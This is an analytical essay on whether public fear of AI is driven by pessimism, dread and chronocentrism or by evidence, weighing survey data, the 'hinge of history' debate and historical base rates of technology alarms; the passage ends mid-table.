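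No published study seems to have asked the same people both how their society has changed and how likely serious harm from AI is. Such a study would need to include questions with known answers, such as how extreme poverty has changed, so that researchers could distinguish people who underrate the present from people who are rightly unhappy with it.

### People who expect the end of the world

In a much larger study, *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,409 Americans about the future, after six pilot studies with 2,079 people. They recruited Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Nearly a third believed the world would end within their lifetime.

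The researchers identified five dimensions of such beliefs. Each participant then read about one of five kinds of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological) and rated how severe it was, how much of it was tolerable and whether extreme action was justified. These actions included spending 10% of national income on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government, according to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026). The table combines results from that account, Petrova's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (2026) and UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*.

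| Dimension | Question | How people with higher scores responded |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | How soon will the end come? | Saw risks as more severe and gave more support to extreme action |
| Human cause | Will human actions bring it about? | Saw risks as more severe and gave more support to extreme action |
| Divine cause | Will God or another supernatural force bring it about? | Gave less support to extreme action |
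| Personal control | How much influence do I have over it? | Tolerated more risk and gave more support to extreme action |
| Emotional valence | Will the end turn out to be good? | Tolerated more risk and gave more support to extreme action |

The researchers had no good explanation for the last result, that people who welcome the end would support drastic measures against it. Together, the beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were. The links remained after the team controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking.

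So people do judge particular dangers in light of a general outlook, and its content matters. People who expect God to end the world soon and people who expect humans to do it may be equally gloomy, but they want different things from governments.

The study is weaker evidence about AI. Only about 280 people, a fifth of the sample, would have rated technological risks, and DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) notes that this category combined AI with disinformation. Expecting the end of the world also differs from thinking that the present is bad. Some participants expected a utopia to follow, and the researchers found that end-of-world beliefs were distinct from general pessimism. Fear of AI could also produce the apocalyptic belief, since someone who has concluded from the evidence that AI could destroy humanity will score high on closeness and human cause and will rate AI as a severe risk.

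### Dread, unfamiliarity and liking

Psychologists who study risk have another explanation for strong fears of new technologies, one that does not depend on pessimism about the era. In the 1970s, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. The participants also rated characteristics of each risk, such as whether people took it voluntarily and whether it could kill many people at once.

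These ratings fell into two clusters, which Slovic confirmed with a longer list of 81 hazards in *Perception of Risk* (1987). One, which he called "dread risk", covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, fatal, potentially catastrophic and unfair in who bears them. The other, "unknown risk", covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science and slow to show their effects. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier laypeople judged it and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Experts' risk ratings followed expected deaths much more closely.

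Nuclear power shows how far perceived risk can diverge from estimated yearly deaths. League members ranked it the riskiest of the 30 items, while experts ranked it twentieth. But when the researchers asked laypeople how many Americans each technology would kill in an average year, their estimate for nuclear power was the lowest. They were worried about a disaster that would not happen in an average year.

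AI would probably score high on both clusters, since it is new, hard to inspect and, in the worst case, catastrophic and beyond control. People could therefore be very concerned about it while thinking harm is unlikely. That would fit both the 73% in the Quinnipiac poll and the median estimate of 5% for extinction.

Dread may not be a mistake. Friedman (2014), in *Divergent Reactions to Risk*, surveyed 3,000 Americans about 100 life-threatening risks and argued that their priorities reflect values more than factual errors. People may know that cars kill more Americans than terrorists do and still think that some victims deserve more protection, or that government should intervene more in some areas than in others. The potential for catastrophe, one component of dread, is plainly relevant to the largest AI risks.

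The affect heuristic is a more worrying source of error. People who use it judge both the risks and the benefits of a thing by how they feel about it. They usually see high-risk technologies as having low benefits, although such technologies are often highly beneficial, which is why people put up with them. Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues reported in 2000 that this inverse link grew stronger when people had to judge quickly. They also found that information about a technology's benefits tended to change judgements of its risk, even though it did not mention risk. For example, people who read that nuclear power was highly beneficial tended to see it as safer.

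If feelings drive judgements of AI in this way, people who expect less good from AI should also expect more harm. Comparing the public with experts is a rough test of this.

### The public and the forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly puts the same questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Two rounds from spring 2026 give a surprising combination:

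| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Median probability of a major harm event by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

The public was the least positive group and also gave the lowest probability of major harm. The first row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and the second comes from the survey of major risks that followed it.

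Ordinary people's estimate is little more than half as high as the forecasters'. If ordinary people were simply exaggerating the dangers of AI, their estimate should be the higher one. The affect heuristic doesn't explain the results either, because superforecasters expected both the most good and the most harm. That makes sense if they think of AI as a powerful technology that will do a great deal of each.

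The public was also more pessimistic than experts on some questions but not others. Only 37% of the public expected AI to make people better at making difficult decisions, compared with 58% of experts. But 67% of the public and 68% of experts expected AI to make people worse at forming personal relationships. A generally pessimistic public should have been gloomier than experts on both questions.

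The comparison leaves several possibilities open, most importantly that people differ in how powerful they expect AI to become. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked panellists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. The public's average was 7.25, compared with 8.06 for experts and 7.89 for superforecasters. The typical member of the public did not expect AI to succeed reliably at eight-hour software tasks until 2037, seven years later than the typical expert.

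People who expect weaker AI may give a lower overall probability of harm even if they are more afraid of powerful AI. Suppose the public puts the chance of very powerful AI by 2050 at 40%, and thinks a major harm event has an 80% chance if it arrives and 5% if it doesn't. The total is 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 35%. Suppose experts put the chance of powerful AI at 80%, and the chance of harm at 75% with it and 10% without it. Their total is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 62%. These invented figures reproduce the survey medians, although this public fears powerful AI slightly more than the experts do. To find out whether this is happening, researchers would have to ask the public how likely harm is if powerful AI arrives and how likely it is if it doesn't.

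The medians also don't show answers far from the middle, including those of any minority with extreme fears. The experts may be the ones who are wrong, since nobody will know for years whether 62% was too high. But at least for harms of this size, the figures rule out one popular story, that a frightened public sees a high chance of disaster and calmer, better-informed people reject it.

The two groups' estimates look closer for extinction. Coleman and colleagues compare their American median of 5% with a median of 6% in a survey of 80 experts on extinction risk. The comparison is rough, because both figures cover extinction from all causes and people who choose to study extinction may worry about it more than other experts do. Still, it gives no sign that the typical American overestimates the danger.

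### Does fear follow the evidence?

A lifelong bias should produce a fairly constant level of fear. In the polls on morality, Americans reported decline at about the same rate for seventy years. Fear of AI has changed much faster. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to trend figures from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Quinnipiac's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that more people were using AI by then and that a slight majority said it was developing faster than they had expected.

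People may have been responding to what AI could now do, or to the growing number of news stories about job losses. Polls can't separate the two. If people were responding to the news, their fear reflects the evidence only as well as the coverage does.

In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI could cause the end of humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives. Both groups saw the same AI progress over those three years, so progress alone does not explain why only liberals became more worried.

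Belief in moral decline does not explain it either. Mastroianni and Gilbert found that conservatives see a larger decline than liberals, so if this belief drove fear of AI, conservatives should be more afraid. Shorter-term pessimism might fit better. Americans tend to become more pessimistic about the country when the other party holds the White House, as it has for most liberals since January 2025, and they may also trust the government less to control AI. YouGov would need to survey the same people over time to show whether those who became more pessimistic about the country also became more afraid of AI.

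A universal bias also makes it hard to explain why attitudes to AI differ so much between countries. Majorities report moral decline almost everywhere they have been polled, but in a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83% of people in China said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39% in the United States. The Chinese participants surveyed by Coleman and colleagues were no more confident about humanity's future than the Americans. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 15%, three times the American figure, though in samples this small the difference could be due to chance.

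## Judging whether the present is an unusually important time

People may also fear AI because of chronocentrism, the belief that their own time matters more than others. Many of the most serious warnings assume that the next few decades will decide humanity's whole future, and people in many earlier centuries could have believed the same about their own time.

The more exceptional the present is, the less the record of past technologies can reveal about the dangers of AI.

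### How much of history one lifetime covers

In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), the essayist Freddie deBoer argues that nobody should assume they live at a special time, just as astronomers since Copernicus have not assumed that the Earth has a special place. He supposes that humanity will last 300,000 years, of which about 250,000 have passed. He writes that a life of 100 years is 0.33% of that, although the correct figure is 0.033%, or 1 in 3,000. It would be a remarkable coincidence if such a short period included the most important time in human history. People who want to matter also have a motive for thinking that their times are important. DeBoer accepts that a special time is possible, but asks for extraordinary evidence.

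Scott Alexander, one of the writers deBoer criticises, replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* (2024) that the right way to measure a lifetime's share of history depends on the kind of event. Asteroids strike regardless of what people do, so it makes sense to count years. The greatest playwright in history could be anybody, so it makes sense to count people, and about 7% of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. Inventions come from technical and economic progress, so Alexander counts progress instead. He estimates that between 15% and 20% of all proportional growth in productivity and output has happened during deBoer's life, and takes 15% as the chance that the greatest advance so far would fall within that life.

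The agricultural and industrial revolutions both transformed the whole economy, so Alexander doubles his figure and puts the chance of another such change in one lifetime at about 30%. This estimate rests on only two past cases and could easily be several times too high or too low. It also assumes that the coming decades will bring as much progress as the last few did. But even 3% would be about ninety times the share that deBoer's method gives.

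Alexander also checks deBoer's method against past dangers. Humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when Soviet equipment wrongly reported incoming American missiles and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. If such dangers were spread evenly over 300,000 years, the chance of the worst one falling in the last 41 would be about 1 in 7,000. Alexander picked this example with hindsight, but Stone Age people had no means of destroying humanity, so any reasonable choice would be recent.

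He says he doesn't know how to calculate the chance of an apocalypse. If the world ended tomorrow, about 7% of all the people who ever lived would be alive to see it, so being one of them would not be an absurd coincidence. But that 7% is not the probability that the world will end.

Strong evidence can also overcome a low starting probability, or prior. Alexander gives the chance of being born in Los Angeles as 0.05%, or odds of about 1 to 2,000. But if a view of the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward is a million times as probable in Los Angeles as elsewhere, seeing it raises the odds to about 500 to 1. It is harder to establish whether anyone has such strong evidence about the present.

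### How strong the evidence would have to be

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill examined that claim in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). He wanted to know whether people who care about the distant future should spend their money now or invest it for later generations, so he defined a time's influence as the amount of good someone could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly at that time. His version of the claim is that we are among the most influential people who will ever live, in a civilization that will last an extremely long time.

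Two views could support the claim that the present is unusually important. The "time of perils" view holds that humanity can now destroy itself but is not yet wise enough to avoid doing so. The "value lock-in" view holds that a technology such as superhuman AI will soon let whoever controls it, or the AI itself, set civilization's values permanently.

MacAskill sets the prior by treating each of us as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If a hundred trillion people will ever live, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. Raising that chance to 1 in 10 would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. By comparison, a randomised trial that barely reaches the usual standard of statistical significance provides a likelihood ratio of around 3, and a ratio of 100 counts as decisive.

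The same arithmetic applies to centuries. If humanity has *n* centuries and each is equally likely to be the most influential, the prior for this one is 1/*n*, or odds of 1 to *n* − 1. Raising that probability to *p* requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of (*n* − 1) × *p* / (1 − *p*).

| Period compared | Prior for this century | Likelihood ratio needed for 10% | Likelihood ratio needed for 50% |
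|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1 in 10 | 1 (no evidence needed) | 9 |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 100 | 11 | 99 |
| 300,000 years | 1 in 3,000 | 333 | 2,999 |
| 10 million years | 1 in 100,000 | about 11,000 | about 100,000 |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 10 million | about 1.1 million | about 10 million |

MacAskill doubts that the evidence comes close to what the longer periods require. In an earlier essay, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he supposed that people in a decisive century would certainly see signs of it, but that people in one ordinary century out of a hundred would see equally convincing signs. The rise of Christianity, the Reformation and the world wars could all have seemed decisive to people living through them. If only one of 100,000 centuries were decisive, about 1,000 of them would still look decisive, so a century that looks decisive would have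 only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being so. MacAskill's own estimate for the present was between 0.1% and 1%, though he called these figures made-up and unstable.

He also gives an example of how the present can seem uniquely important. In the third century BC, Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rival Chinese states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Li Si was right that the moment was important, but he exaggerated how rare it was. Qin unified China in 221 BC, and although the dynasty soon collapsed, emperors ruled China for most of the next two thousand years.

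### Whether later people will have more influence

MacAskill's second argument is inductive. An educated European in 1600 knew nothing of the risk from asteroids and could not have reduced it. They probably believed that witches could summon storms, and accepted slavery and torture. MacAskill would rather this person had passed money on to us than tried to improve the distant future directly. Since knowledge is still growing, he expects that later people will be able to do more good with the same resources than we can.

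Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that "influential" is ambiguous. In the ordinary sense, earlier people have more influence because they can affect everyone who comes later. MacAskill avoids this result by excluding investment, which he takes to include time spent persuading more people to become impartial altruists. Yet he suggests that people in 1600 may have had influence through religious institutions, which also work by changing people's values. Mogensen finds no clear principle for counting influence through religious institutions but not through persuading people to become altruists.

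A person choosing between spending and investing also needs to compare how much good each does. Suppose that $1,000 spent directly did 10 units of good in 1900 and does 20 now, and that the same is true of $1,000 invested. Direct spending has become twice as effective, but so has investing, so the change gives no reason to prefer either.

The inductive argument has little bearing on how dangerous AI is. People in 2200 may know far better how to spend money, but the people alive now would have to deal with any danger that arrives this century.

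### Disputes about the prior

Mogensen also objects to how MacAskill uses random sampling. MacAskill's hinge claim assumes that humanity has an enormous future, whereas Parfit thought the present was decisive because humanity might not survive it. When the length of the future is uncertain, the prior is the average of 1/*n* over all possible lengths *n*, which can be very different from 1 divided by the average length.

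Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that humanity has a million centuries left, counting this one. The prior that this century is the most influential one left should then be slightly over 10%, because if it is the last, it is certainly the most influential one left. Basing the prior on the average number of centuries left, about 900,000, would wrongly give 1 in 900,000. In Mogensen's own example, a 10% chance that the present generation is the last makes the prior at least ten trillion times as high as one of MacAskill's figures.

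These examples assume a 10% risk of extinction, so they are not evidence that the risk is that high. But they do show that a sceptic can't use the low prior to argue that extinction is unlikely, because the prior depends on how likely extinction is.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues that most of the coincidence in living at a decisive time comes from living so early. Suppose that 100 trillion people will ever live. Only one in a thousand of them can be among the first 100 billion, as we roughly are. Anyone who believes in such a long future has already accepted that coincidence. If the decisive time falls among those first 100 billion people, and about a tenth of them are alive today, the further coincidence is only one in ten. An early time could well be decisive, because a small population on one planet is easier to wipe out than one spread across distant stars. Shlegeris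 admits that the argument has a strange implication, which is that people who find it too improbable that we live this early should conclude that humanity has no long future or that we live in a simulation.

MacAskill agrees that there are reasons to expect early people to be more influential, but he treats them as evidence for updating the prior rather than as part of it. Both approaches give the same final probability, as long as the reasons are counted only once.

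Toby Ord, another philosopher, suggested using a Jeffreys prior, a standard starting point for estimating an unknown rate. With this prior, something that has not happened in *n* centuries has a 1 in (2*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next. That chance is 1 in 202 if the count starts with agriculture, about 100 centuries ago, and 1 in 5,002 if it starts with our species, 2,500 centuries ago. MacAskill objects that the result depends too much on where the count starts, and that the method would have led people to expect the decisive time long ago. Still, both figures are far higher than 1 in 100,000, because neither depends on how long humanity will last.

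### Growth that cannot last

Economic growth offers more direct evidence that the present is unusual. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for generations, which seems normal to anyone alive today. In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, calculates that an economy growing by 2% a year would double about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size, but the galaxy has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms. He concludes that at most about eighty more centuries can have growth this fast. Growth may slow to a halt, accelerate until it reaches a physical limit, or end in a collapse.

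Some readers objected that people could keep getting more value out of the same materials, but Karnofsky disputes this in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. The limit probably comes much sooner anyway. After 1,000 years of 2% annual growth, the economy would be about 400 million times as large as today's, and using materials more cleverly seems unlikely to produce that much growth.

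DeBoer also objects that progress has slowed since about 1970 and that electricity, sanitation and modern medicines changed life far more than the iPhone did. But Karnofsky argues in the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century* that if growth is slowing for good, people today still live at a very unusual time, the tail end of the fastest growth there will ever be.

MacAskill considers growth the best argument against his own position. He writes that someone who sees a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth should give at least a 10% chance that it falls within the 10,000 years around the present. Spreading that 10% evenly over 100 centuries gives each a prior of 0.1%, a hundred times the earlier prior of 1 in 100,000. Raising the probability for this century to 10% then takes a likelihood ratio of 111 instead of 11,000. For someone certain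 that the decisive century is one of Karnofsky's eighty, a ratio of 9 would be enough. MacAskill answers that fast growth narrows the period to a few thousand years, but doesn't show that this century matters more than the next few centuries.

He has since become much less sceptical. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he said that people who modelled the causes of change in detail had made better predictions about COVID-19, solar power and AI than people who expected broad trends to continue. He admitted that this comparison was informal, and that superforecasters did not share many of his views. He also argues that companies are raising investment in AI from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once, so the next five to ten years should bring unusually fast progress. That would make these years special for AI even if the century were otherwise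 ordinary.

### An ordinary century can still be dangerous

A disaster can happen in a century that is not the most important ever. The Black Death struck in the fourteenth century, which few people would call the most influential in history. If each of ten centuries, starting with this one, had a 5% chance of a global catastrophe, none would be special, but the risk in this one would still be 5%. The argument that our own time is unlikely to be the most important has even less bearing on a major harm event, since a society could suffer several in one decade.

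Extinction is different because it can happen only once. If every century has a 0.1% risk of extinction, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 centuries, but less than 1 chance in 20,000 of surviving 10,000. Anyone who thinks this century is typical must therefore believe either that the present risk is tiny or that humanity probably won't last very long. Shlegeris finds a short future easier to believe, because people know more about present dangers, such as nuclear weapons, than about how long humanity will last.

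Influence in MacAskill's sense is also different from danger. If extinction were likely this century and nobody could do anything about it, the century would be extremely dangerous but not influential. He wrote in the 2019 essay that it may be right to spend heavily on reducing extinction risks whether the hinge claim has a 30% chance of being true or only 0.1%.

The special-time argument is therefore a good reason to doubt confident claims that AI will determine humanity's whole future within a few decades, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI could kill many people.

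### How well contemporaries judge importance

The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in 1965 that nobody can judge the historical importance of an event at the time, even with complete information about the present, because its importance depends on what happens later. *Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) tested this using 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department and its embassies sent between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, official historians selected 1,723 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, for the published record of American foreign policy.

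The researchers estimated how important each cable had seemed at the time with a score that combined 22 pieces of information, such as the cable's level of secrecy and whether it was meant for the president. The highest-scoring cables were only four percentage points more likely to be selected than the lowest-scoring ones.

Four percentage points is a large difference when historians select so few cables. For 1979, the researchers' best cut-off marked 770 cables as important. The historians had selected 17 of those, and 151 of the other 320,884. Selected cables were therefore about 43 times as likely to score high (17 of 168) as the rest (753 of 321,486). Historians had selected about 1 in 1,900 cables overall and 1 in 45 of the high-scoring ones, but 98% of the high-scoring cables were still false alarms. Matthew Connelly, a historian on the team, described "a kind of narcissism of the present"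 to Scientific American.

A machine-learning model that also used the cables' text did better, with 27 correct choices out of 200, but still missed most of the selected cables. It gave one of its lowest scores to a cable about a policy against hiring gay people, which scholars now see as part of the history of gay rights.

The scores imperfectly reflect what diplomats thought, because two historians chose the weights long afterwards and a cable can be secret without being important. Some of the model's choices are also wrongly counted as false alarms. The official historians had no reason to print every cable about the same negotiations, and 83 of the model's 173 false alarms concerned the same subjects as its correct choices.

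The figure of 43 doesn't carry over directly to centuries, but it is of the same order as MacAskill's guess of 100, and using it shows how much the conclusion depends on the prior. A likelihood ratio of 43 raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 2,300, and a prior of 1 in 80 to 35%.

### How important forecasters expect AI to be

Forecasters can avoid some of this difficulty by comparing AI with earlier technologies instead of ranking centuries. The ten-level scale that the Forecasting Research Institute uses for this is the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised. In spring 2026, experts and superforecasters gave these average probabilities for AI's impact by 2040:

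| Level | Meaning | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or below | At most the technology of a decade | Credit cards (level 7) | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10 | Technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

The institute had asked the same question nine months earlier. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely outcome in 2025 and "technology of the century" in 2026. However, of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% went up by more than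 one level and 11% went down by more than one.

The names of the levels also suggest a rough base rate. If a technology of the millennium arrives about once in a thousand years, the chance of one arriving in the 14 years to 2040 is about 1.4%. Experts give AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10, so they are implicitly giving the evidence about AI a likelihood ratio of nearly 40. Anyone who counts progress instead of years, as Alexander does, would start from a higher base rate and need less evidence.

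The scale measures the size of a technology's effects, good or bad, so a high level doesn't in itself predict harm. The level does suggest which past cases to compare with AI. The experts' figures imply about a 65% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be no greater than electricity's, and historians have ample records of what people feared from technologies of that size and what happened. For the remaining 35%, the scale's examples are agriculture and the rise of humans, which both began long before writing, so there are no written records of what people feared at the time.

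## Counting what past alarms about technology were worth

Historians can count how many past warnings about technologies on the scale of electricity were right, but the result depends on which warnings they include. Someone who thinks fear of AI is overblown will remember the panics over novels, jazz and comic books, while someone who shares the fear will remember asbestos and leaded petrol.

A good reference class has a rule for choosing cases that doesn't depend on how they turned out. The count also needs a definition of success, and a reasonable one is that a warning was right if the harm it described happened, or would have happened if nobody had acted.

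### Fears that faded

In the 1860s, British newspapers reported that passengers had suddenly turned violent on trains, and some doctors thought the jolting and speed could injure the brain. No epidemic of railway madness followed. But Victorians who feared collisions were right, so people can give both foolish and sound warnings about the same technology.

Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, describes the regularly recurring fears about children and media as a cycle with four stages. A new technology spreads, and adults start to worry about what it does to the young. Politicians take up the cause, which makes them look tough on an industry, but leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have no general theory of how media affect people. Before they have finished, a newer technology arrives and the cycle restarts.

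Radio prompted this kind of alarm in the 1930s and 1940s. Americans owned 1.5 million sets in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941, the paediatrician Mary Preston studied hundreds of children and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Psychiatrists and psychologists later asked nearly identical questions about comic books, television, video games and social media.

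In Orben's account, each of these disputes ended because people started worrying about the next medium, not because evidence settled it. The cycle is therefore good evidence that adults will worry about almost any new medium, but weaker evidence that the worries were false.

Grady and Castro describe a "tech panic cycle" in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. In this cycle, fear starts low, rises to hysteria, subsides as the public gets used to the technology, and then moves on to something else. Their examples are printed books, recorded sound and film. In 1927, for instance, a physician at Heidelberg blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. They conclude that fear of generative AI will follow the same course and that lawmakers should wait.

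All three examples come from the creative industries and involve technologies that are now popular, so the cycle could hardly have ended any other way. Grady and Castro also call musicians' fear of losing their jobs to recordings clearly unfounded, but it had some basis. When films acquired soundtracks around 1930, roughly 20,000 American musicians who had accompanied silent films lost their work. Live music as a whole recovered, but that did little to help those musicians at the time.

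Fear can also fade while the danger remains. In 1924, several workers making the lead additive for petrol died of poisoning, and New York City and other places banned leaded fuel. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General reported in 1926 that it saw no good grounds for prohibition. The bans ended, and the public lost interest for about forty years while cars spread lead across the country. Until the 1960s, the episode looked like a passing panic about technology.

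*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) argues more carefully from the same history. People feared that writing, printing, the telephone and the internet would weaken the mind, and because these predictions failed, any new one should start with a lower probability. But earlier tools mostly stored and transmitted thoughts, whereas AI agents can also do the reasoning, so the past cases may be a poor guide to AI's effects. This argument concerns mental decline, and a long run of mistaken fears about the mind is little evidence about the dangers of poisons, accidents or weapons.

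### Warnings that people ignored

The best-known collection of neglected warnings is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. Asbestos is one of its clearest cases. In 1898, the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs and that its particles were sharp and jagged under a microscope. Britain did not ban the last forms of asbestos until 1999. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* refers to hundreds of thousands of deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes.

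In 1925, the physician Alice Hamilton and the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes from leaded petrol would slowly poison the public. The lead went on to damage the brains of children around the world. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

These cases show that societies can ignore a sound warning for decades, but not how often warnings are sound, because the first volume collected cases in which early warnings had been right and nobody had acted in time. Its editors also looked for cases of needless precaution and invited industry to submit examples, but found none they considered suitable.

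### The 88 supposed false alarms

In the second volume, Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap with *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a handful of books that criticise environmental and health scares. They then checked each case against reviews by international scientific bodies or, if there were none, against national reviews and journal articles.

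A case qualified as a "regulatory false positive" only if the authorities had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the risk did not exist. Their list of cases divides as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Evidence still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
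| Alarm without regulation | 11 | Autism and the MMR vaccine, coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution would create another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false positive | 4 | Saccharin, swine flu (1976), food irradiation, southern corn leaf blight |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are rare compared with neglected dangers, but their figures do not support that comparison because they never counted neglected dangers in the same way. The figure of four out of 88 also depends heavily on how they define a false positive. Their definition excludes the MMR scare, for example, because governments kept recommending the vaccine, even though the scare was false and led many British parents to refuse it.

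The same table can support very different success rates for warnings. Among the cases with a firm verdict, 28 risks were real and 4 were not, so 88% of the warnings were right. If the 11 unregulated alarms were all false, the figure drops to 65%. If every case in the table other than the 28 real risks counts as a failure, it drops to 32%.

The chapter is based on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argues that the paper's criteria label highly uncertain risks as real. He says some of the verdicts treat a statistical association as a proven cause, or a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumption as the true value. At least one verdict supports his objection. The list classes homocysteine, a substance in the blood,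 as a real cause of hardened arteries, but lowering it with vitamins did not prevent heart attacks in large trials.

The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, made a similar complaint in a comment published by Cambridge Network. It called the confidence threshold subjective and accused the agency of having a political agenda. It also wrongly said the agency had left the MMR question open. The chapter describes large studies that found no link with autism.

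Other verdicts understate the harm. Mad cow disease and its human form are on the uncertain list, although the human form has killed more than 170 people in Britain. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections and several deaths, is among the alarms without regulation.

The list is still informative because its bias runs against warnings, as critics compiled most of it to show that warnings are usually wrong. Even if Cox is right about a third of the 28 cases counted as real risks, about one in five of the critics' own examples was a real danger.

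### A fairer sample

The sociologist Allan Mazur drew on a more neutral source, Edward Lawless's 1977 study of technologies that became public controversies in the United States between 1948 and 1971. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports that Mazur took 31 health warnings from the study and judged them with decades of hindsight. Their subjects included fluoridation, birth control pills and nuclear weapons tests, according to his publisher, Routledge. Mazur found that 18 of the 31 warnings (58%) were valid.

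Lawless chose the cases before anyone knew how most of them would turn out, which makes this the best available base rate. But with only 31 cases, chance alone could easily have moved the figure anywhere from about 40% to 75%. One person judged all the cases, and they were warnings that had attracted national attention, so they leave out the many others that specialists must have raised and nobody remembers.

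Mazur also looked for signs that could have separated true warnings from false ones at the start. True warnings more often came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from officials or campaigners. They also tended to appear when the news was not already full of health scares. The amount of hype made no difference in this sample, so the study does not support dismissing a warning because the media exaggerate it. Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring* (1962) was an exception in both source and timing. She was writing as a journalist and a citizen, soon after a false alarm about cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide.

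### Three ways to count

The following fourteen alarms are well-known cases, not a random sample, but they show how the success rate changes with the definition of the class.

| Alarm | Who warned, and of what | Evidence at the time | What happened | Was it right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway travel, 1860s | Doctors and newspapers: speed and jolting cause madness | Scattered incidents | No epidemic of madness | No; almost certain |
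| Overhead electric wires, 1880s | New Yorkers and their newspapers: electrocution | Fatal accidents | More deaths, until the city forced wires underground | Yes; almost certain |
| Asbestos, 1898 | Lucy Deane: lung disease | Sick workers, sharp dust under the microscope | Hundreds of thousands of deaths | Yes; certain |
| Leaded petrol, 1925 | Hamilton and Henderson: slow mass poisoning | Lead's known toxicity, dead workers | Brain damage in children worldwide | Yes; certain |
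| Radio crime dramas, 1941 | Mary Preston: addiction and ill health | A study of several hundred children | The worry faded | Probably not; weak evidence |
| Atomic bomb, 1942 | Edward Teller: a blast might ignite the atmosphere | Nuclear physics | Colleagues calculated that it could not, and tests confirmed it | No; certain |
| Comic books, 1954 | Fredric Wertham: delinquency | His own patients, whose stories he partly altered | Publishers censored comics; youth violence continued | Probably not; fairly sure |
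| Population growth, 1968 | Paul Ehrlich: hundreds of millions will starve in the 1970s | Population outgrowing harvests | Famines killed a few million | No; almost certain |
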